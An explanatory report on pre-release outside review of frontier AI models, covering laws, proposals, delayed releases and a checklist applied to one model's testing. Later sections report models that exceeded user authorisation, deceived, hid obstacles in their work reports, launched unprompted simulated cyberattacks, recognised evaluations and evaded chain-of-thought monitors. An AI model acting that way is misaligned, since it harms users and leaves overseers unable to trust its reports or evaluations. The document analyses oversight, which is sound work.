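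A private reviewer that found an urgent danger could still take the evidence to the Commerce Department, unless its contract prohibited this. Reviewers should therefore insist on confidentiality terms that let them report severe risks to the government.

### State laws and the annual audit

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time they launch a new frontier model, a report on their assessment of its catastrophic risks. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but developers don't have to involve any, and California has no power to hold back the model.

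New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, but it won't require an outside review before release.

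Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit. In July, Lehane (2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*) described Illinois as the latest state to advance frontier safety legislation. Anyone relying on the audit would need to know when a given developer's first one is due.

An annual audit is valuable because public examples of a full compliance audit are so hard to find, but it does not hold up a release. If an auditor finishes in January and the developer launches a new model in February, the auditor might not look at that launch until the following January, when the model could already be obsolete. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so one audit could easily come after all four. A compliance audit would also miss any weakness in the framework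 itself.

State law can make a private agreement stronger. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer wrote a reviewer's right to delay into its framework, releasing a model despite the reviewer's objection could break the law as well as the contract. The penalty is small compared with the revenue from a major model, but a public lawsuit would be embarrassing. An auditor could also check whether the developer had respected the right. The developer could later remove the right, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

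### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's binding AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act, and its safety chapter commits signatories to use independent external evaluators. Press accounts differ on whether the EU requires outside evaluation because both documents apply.

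Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory that ignores it can no longer rely on it as evidence that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies, and it could try to do so with its own tests.

A signatory to the Code may skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable model the signatory has already assessed. This should rarely apply to a new top-end model, which can usually do more than its predecessors. A signatory may also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few organisations do this work, signatories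 could plausibly use this second exception quite often.

The evaluator cannot stop the release, because the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer then sends a model report, with any available reports from outside evaluators, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the developer can deliver it up to 15 business days after release if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Even when the full report is on time, the developer can release the model before the AI Office has read it.

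The public may see less of the report than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

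This is much more power than any private reviewer has, but the Act does not set a period before launch in which the Commission must use it. If the Commission does nothing, the developer can release the model. A recall would do little once a developer had published a model's weights.

Under the Code, an objection that a private evaluator includes in its report should reach the Commission's AI Office with the model report, even if the developer disagrees with it. Evaluators should therefore make sure the developer passes on their full text, not its own summary.

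### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed in the House by Republican representative Jay Obernolte. The details below come from its 22 July text.

The bill would require an annual compliance audit of every large developer. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Verifiers would have a broader job than auditors, judging whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally. They would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

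The company would have 14 days to describe how it would carry out the recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was enough. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules would make the right to a written answer law, but the company could still release a model before answering, even the day after receiving a damning report.

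The bill deals well with some of the pressures on reviewers. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give them a strong reason to report problems, even though the developer had hired them.

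Only the Commerce Secretary could block a model. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. METR's objection to Anthropic's February Risk Report would not have qualified, because METR agreed that the risk was very low.

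The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the order arrives on day 0, the company has until day 10 to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, so the decision could come as late as day 40. That would leave at most five days to issue a final order, because the provisional order lapses by day 45. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

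Release is therefore the default at expiry. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and the company could challenge them in federal court. Until a final order followed, the company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, which would probably override much of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

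One weakness is the definition of a frontier model, which depends on training with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise this threshold, but only Congress could lower it, even if more efficient algorithms let a developer train a very dangerous model with less computing power.

### Other proposals for review before release

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a launch. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, which would resemble a compulsory record of disagreement, but the blueprint does not require publication before the launch.

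The blueprint would also stop federal agencies from using frontier models without a recognised safety evaluation. This might influence a developer with large government contracts more than CAISI's advice would. The Institute accepts that denying CAISI a veto avoids creating a single government censor, but it thinks the lack of a veto is the weakest part of the design for catastrophic risks, since neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. If CAISI misses its deadline, the Institute would prefer a time-limited extension to automatic permission.

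Anthropic would give the government more power. Under its June proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

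On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Unlike OpenAI, Amodei would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal minimum. Companies could still be sued even if they had met every requirement.

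Some politicians think this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, has the more limited aim of making government vetting mandatory before release.

Another possibility is an industry standards body, an idea associated with Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compares it to FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA collects fees from its members and can expel them. An AI equivalent could pay specialists better than a government agency can, but the companies it tested would fund it. Sacks says the body would test and approve models before release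 and report to the government. He therefore calls the "self" in self-regulation a fig leaf, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces.

The table compares the main rules and the two most detailed proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Outside review before release? | Who can block or postpone? | When time runs out | Public result |
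|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Voluntary, for cyber risks | Nobody | Developer may release | None required |
| US export controls (in force) | No | Commerce Department | No published limit | No published criteria |
| State laws (California in force; New York from January 2027; Illinois advanced by July 2026) | No; Illinois adds an annual audit | Nobody | No review period | Mainly the developer's own disclosures |
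| EU Code of Practice (binding on signatories as a commitment) | Yes, with two exceptions | Only the developer | Launch does not wait for the AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Not by an outsider | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | No deadline before launch | No general duty to publish evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No; a verifier reports at least every six months | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Orders lapse unless renewed or replaced | Redacted reports and final orders |
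| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Yes, by CAISI | Nobody | Developer may release | Findings and the developer's response |

### Objections to a government veto

A government that can block a model can use this power for political ends, for example by delaying models from companies that had criticised the president or speeding up approval for those that had supported him. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

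The FRONTIER Act would partly address this objection by requiring the Secretary to give written reasons for a final order, show the company the evidence and prove at the hearing that the evidence was adequate. However, the Secretary is a political appointee who would have to consult the department's AI security chief but could ignore the advice. A provisional order could also keep a product off the market for up to 45 days before a court could consider whether it was justified. Even so, the Act would improve on the present situation, in which the government has already shut down a company's models without publishing its criteria.

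Publishing the criteria for review would help under any of these systems. De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long stated the key lengths or processing speeds at which they apply, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could similarly publish the capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model without revealing how they test for them.

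Government reviewers may also lack the staff to finish on time. An earlier draft bill by Obernolte and the Democratic representative Lori Trahan implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with this budget, the main constraint would be hiring rather than computing power, because AI companies can pay experts more. If five developers each released a major model every two months, CAISI would have 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, it would need two or three full teams working continuously, and more if several companies released models at once.

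The Institute replies that there are few enough developers for the government to assess them directly, without waiting years for a market of private auditors to develop. Congress could also delay the requirement until the agency was ready. The Institute particularly warns against overriding state laws before the federal system works, because neither might be in effect for a period.

Sacks worries mainly that review would delay releases. He calls the standards body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that models will wait in line while China catches up. He points out that regulators can take years to approve aircraft and medicines. A statutory time limit would prevent most of this delay if the agency could not keep extending it. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A 30-day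 review would take up a noticeable part of that lead, but it would delay sales more than research, since the company could keep developing its next model. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China so that American companies have time to take more care.

This argument is weaker if the wait is long or if the rule also stops internal research. It also assumes that the export controls would work. A government could reduce the drawbacks of delay by reviewing only models substantially more capable than those already on sale, and by allowing a limited release during the review.

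Review may favour the largest companies. Horwitz expects them to cope more easily with a review period because they have more money and more mature security programmes. Le Pogam fears that they will write the rules and shut out competitors. The secrecy of the White House framework adds to their advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read it are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

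The usual response is to exempt smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires licensed verifiers only for developers with billions of dollars in revenue. This protects most start-ups, but it could also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would cover that company, but the Institute warns that audits and evaluations could then become a costly barrier for a start-up just as it reached the frontier. The government could reduce this barrier by publishing its tests and paying for a new developer's first review.

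## Checking whether outside review changed a release decision

Developers and the US government held back or restricted several frontier models in 2026. These cases show who has used the power to delay a release and how much outside reviewers were involved. A delay that follows a critical review may have another cause, so a reader has to establish who made the decision, what evidence they relied on, how long the delay lasted, and what any outside reviewer contributed.

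### Models that companies held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model fell short in the company's internal tests, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model also deceived more than its predecessor. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers.

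An outside study came out the same day. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that UK AISI had found GPT-6 Astra launching unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The study concerned a model OpenAI had already released, and Jain cited the company's own standards to explain the cancellation, so the timing doesn't show that the study stopped GPT-6.1. UK AISI may have warned OpenAI privately beforehand, though nothing in these accounts suggests it.

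OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later. Outsiders can't easily tell how it passed where GPT-6.1 had failed. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 on this, but Jain's statement did not specify what result would have been good enough. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

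Anthropic held back its Mythos models for longer. It had the first of them in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei listed this among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially, and said the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The claim is plausible, since by October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own choice. The partners had early access to defend computer systems, not to review whether the model was ready for the public.

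### What Anthropic postponed in November

Press accounts differ on what Anthropic announced on 30 November. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei's essay supports this account, since Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that pretraining would start later "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, instead describes a paused release, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also treats the six weeks as a delay to the model itself.

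The confusion probably arose because Anthropic announced two delays at once. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* both report them. The six-week delay applies only to pretraining. Anthropic separately put off the general release of some frontier models until it considers itself good enough at detecting and preventing misuse.

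The next model doesn't exist yet, so it can't have failed a test. Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the postponement, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

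METR's publication can't have prompted Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining. METR published its finding, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, on 5 November. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" ten days earlier, in a 26 October filing for its share sale. METR had been studying the company since August, so its questions or early results might have had some influence, but Amodei gave another reason.

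Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin. It still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. METR's embedded team is well placed to check the dates and could publish what it finds. Amodei calls the company's measures voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise, so for now Anthropic can also shorten the delay.

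Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI has also paused training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. A training pause can make later models safer, but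 it should not count as a delayed release.

### Models that the government restricted

In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that officials approved access customer by customer because of security concerns. The restricted phase lasted 13 days. OpenAI formally made the decision, but De Mooy thinks the process had no legal basis and relied on government pressure and developers' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She estimates that roughly 100 organisations had approved access, chosen by unpublished criteria.

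METR and SecureBio both tested the model around this time, but accounts of the rollout attribute its timing to the government. SecureBio tested the safeguards during the restricted phase but does not seem to have caused that phase.

The government went further with Anthropic's Fable, using an export-control order that led to a 19-day shutdown. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release. If users could easily get around those safeguards, they would have much of what Anthropic had decided to withhold.

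An outside tester could have supplied evidence on this point before launch by trying to break the safeguards. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can judge how much weight officials gave any test.

### Who held the power in each case

As far as these accounts show, no private reviewer delayed any of the five models on its own authority. This fits the published terms, which give no private reviewer that power. But a confidential contract could grant it, and a developer might postpone a launch after a private warning without crediting the reviewer, so five prominent cases can't establish that a private reviewer has never delayed a release.

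| Model | Who held the power | Stated reason | Length of delay or restriction | Known part of private reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic | Cyber safeguards not ready | About four months | Not stated |
| Claude Fable and related models | US government | No published criteria | 19 days, after release | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 | US government, by request; OpenAI complied | Security concerns | 13 days | METR and SecureBio tested it; no known effect on the date |
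| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Results of internal tests | Never released; successor came 50 days later | None disclosed |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Higher safety standard | At least six weeks, before pretraining | None disclosed |

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the major developers already have third parties test their models before release, but that this does not give the tests "any teeth". He is right that the tests do not give reviewers the power to delay a release. But a reviewer can get a developer to fix a model without changing its launch date, and a list of delayed releases would not include those cases.

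### Six questions to ask of a review

A reader can look for these smaller effects in the system card, the reviewer's own report and the developer's safety framework.

1. **Did the reviewer finish before launch?** The important date is when the developer received the findings. A report published after launch may have reached the developer in time, and one published on launch day may have arrived too late to change anything.
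2. **Did the reviewer test the version that shipped?** "Release candidate" or "launch candidate" is a good sign, but the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards afterwards.
3. **Did the reviewer get the agreed time and access?** This requires knowing what the two sides agreed, as well as what the reviewer received. Disclosures under AEF-1 are the best place to look.
4. **Did a finding change the model or its safeguards?** The strongest evidence is a result from before the change and another from after it, both measured by the reviewer.
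5. **Did the developer answer the objection?** A repair counts as an answer if the reviewer confirms it. A general statement that the developer values outside feedback does not.
6. **Who signed the override?** If the developer released the model over an unresolved objection, a named person should have given reasons.

Missing information should count as "unknown". If neither the developer nor the reviewer described their exchange, readers shouldn't assume either that the developer ignored the reviewer or that it listened. The fourth question should get the most weight, since a developer can meet every deadline and answer every letter without making anything safer.

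A reviewer's ties to the developer affect how much weight a favourable answer deserves. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Requiring reviewers to disclose their ties is therefore more realistic than requiring them to have none.

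### The questions applied to GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good test of the checklist because it dates each step. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The public summary followed on 2 December.

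| Question | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finished before launch? | Yes | OpenAI had the final report four days before launch, although the public had to wait until 15 days after it |
| Tested the version that shipped? | Probably | SecureBio tested launch-candidate configurations, including some with full production safeguards; OpenAI had 11 more days in which it could have changed them |
| Agreed time and access? | Access was broad; whether OpenAI kept to an agreed period is unknown | SecureBio had 15 weekdays from access to final report and received a version without biological safeguards |
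| Did a finding change the model? | Yes, apparently | Refusals on one test rose from 2.1% to 100% after SecureBio's interim report |
| Objection answered? | Yes, in practice | OpenAI supplied an updated version, and SecureBio retested it |
| Who signed an override? | Not needed for this finding | OpenAI changed the model before launch |

The refusal finding came from a test of whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI protects its models partly with classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block risky biology requests. SecureBio tested some versions with the classifiers off to see whether the model itself would refuse. Earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless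 one and kept helping with the evasion, which could still teach a user techniques that would work on the dangerous sequence.

Every version with full production safeguards refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been blocked even without the change. The model's own refusals matter when an attacker gets past the classifiers or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio's finding therefore led OpenAI to restore a second layer of protection, which is a real effect but a smaller one than stopping an otherwise open route to a weapon.

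OpenAI might have noticed the weakness anyway. It reports in its system card that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after seeing them become easier to jailbreak. It is unclear from the passage Mowshowitz quotes whose tests revealed this, or whether it was the same change. Still, SecureBio reported a specific fault and OpenAI then supplied a version without it, which is better evidence of influence than most public reviews provide.

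It is harder to tell how general the repair was. Barez warned, in connection with GPT-6.1, that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may not fix the problem itself. SecureBio also ran a separate refusal test and had virologists question the model by hand. Those results are better evidence than a perfect score on the original test of whether the repair extends to other requests.

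The timetable was much better than the four business days SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra, but still shorter than the 20 in AEF-1. SecureBio had the updated configurations for only six weekdays before its final report. Its review changed what OpenAI released, but nothing in SecureBio's dates suggests that the review delayed the launch.

The first question is harder to answer for the British government's cyber test of the same model. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 1 December, two weeks after the launch. That date alone does not show whether OpenAI had the results when it approved the release. UK AISI could settle this in future reports by including the date it gave the developer its findings.

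### What a passed review can show

UK AISI's test also illustrates what capability tests can prove. Its staff spent five months building a simulated company network with no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

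UK AISI stressed that such results show a model's minimum capabilities. A success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure would have been much less informative, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. The models UK AISI tested also lacked the cyber safeguards of the public versions, so the result does not measure what an ordinary user could achieve.

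Safeguard tests have a related limit, because a model that passes perfectly can still fail in use. Suppose a model refuses all *n* dangerous prompts in a test, and the prompts are a random sample of those it will meet in use. The 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is then about 3/*n*. With 300 prompts, the bound is about 1%, or about 10,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. Attackers also choose the prompts most likely to work, so the test sample is never really random.

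The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Mowshowitz expects the tests to become more misleading over time, so he concludes that developers are losing ground if a new model only matches its predecessor's alignment scores.

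Passing a safety test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and their tests would catch it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the model would recognise half of the tests that should have caught it and behave well in them, the tests catch the tendency only 40% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance to only about 6%, even though reviewers see the same perfect score.

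Tests of a single model can also miss what happens when many agents work together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test a system of agents instead of one model. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, says the size of a group can change how its members behave. A customer who runs hundreds of copies of a model may therefore be relying mostly on evidence from single copies.

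These doubts are good reasons to monitor a model after release and limit what it can access, but they don't make testing pointless. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, concedes that it is hard to know at any moment whether evaluations are sufficient, but he considers their results some of the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen doubts that test results reveal much about behavior outside the test settings, but he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Testing also uncovered the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 and the missing refusals in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI might otherwise have released both models with those problems.
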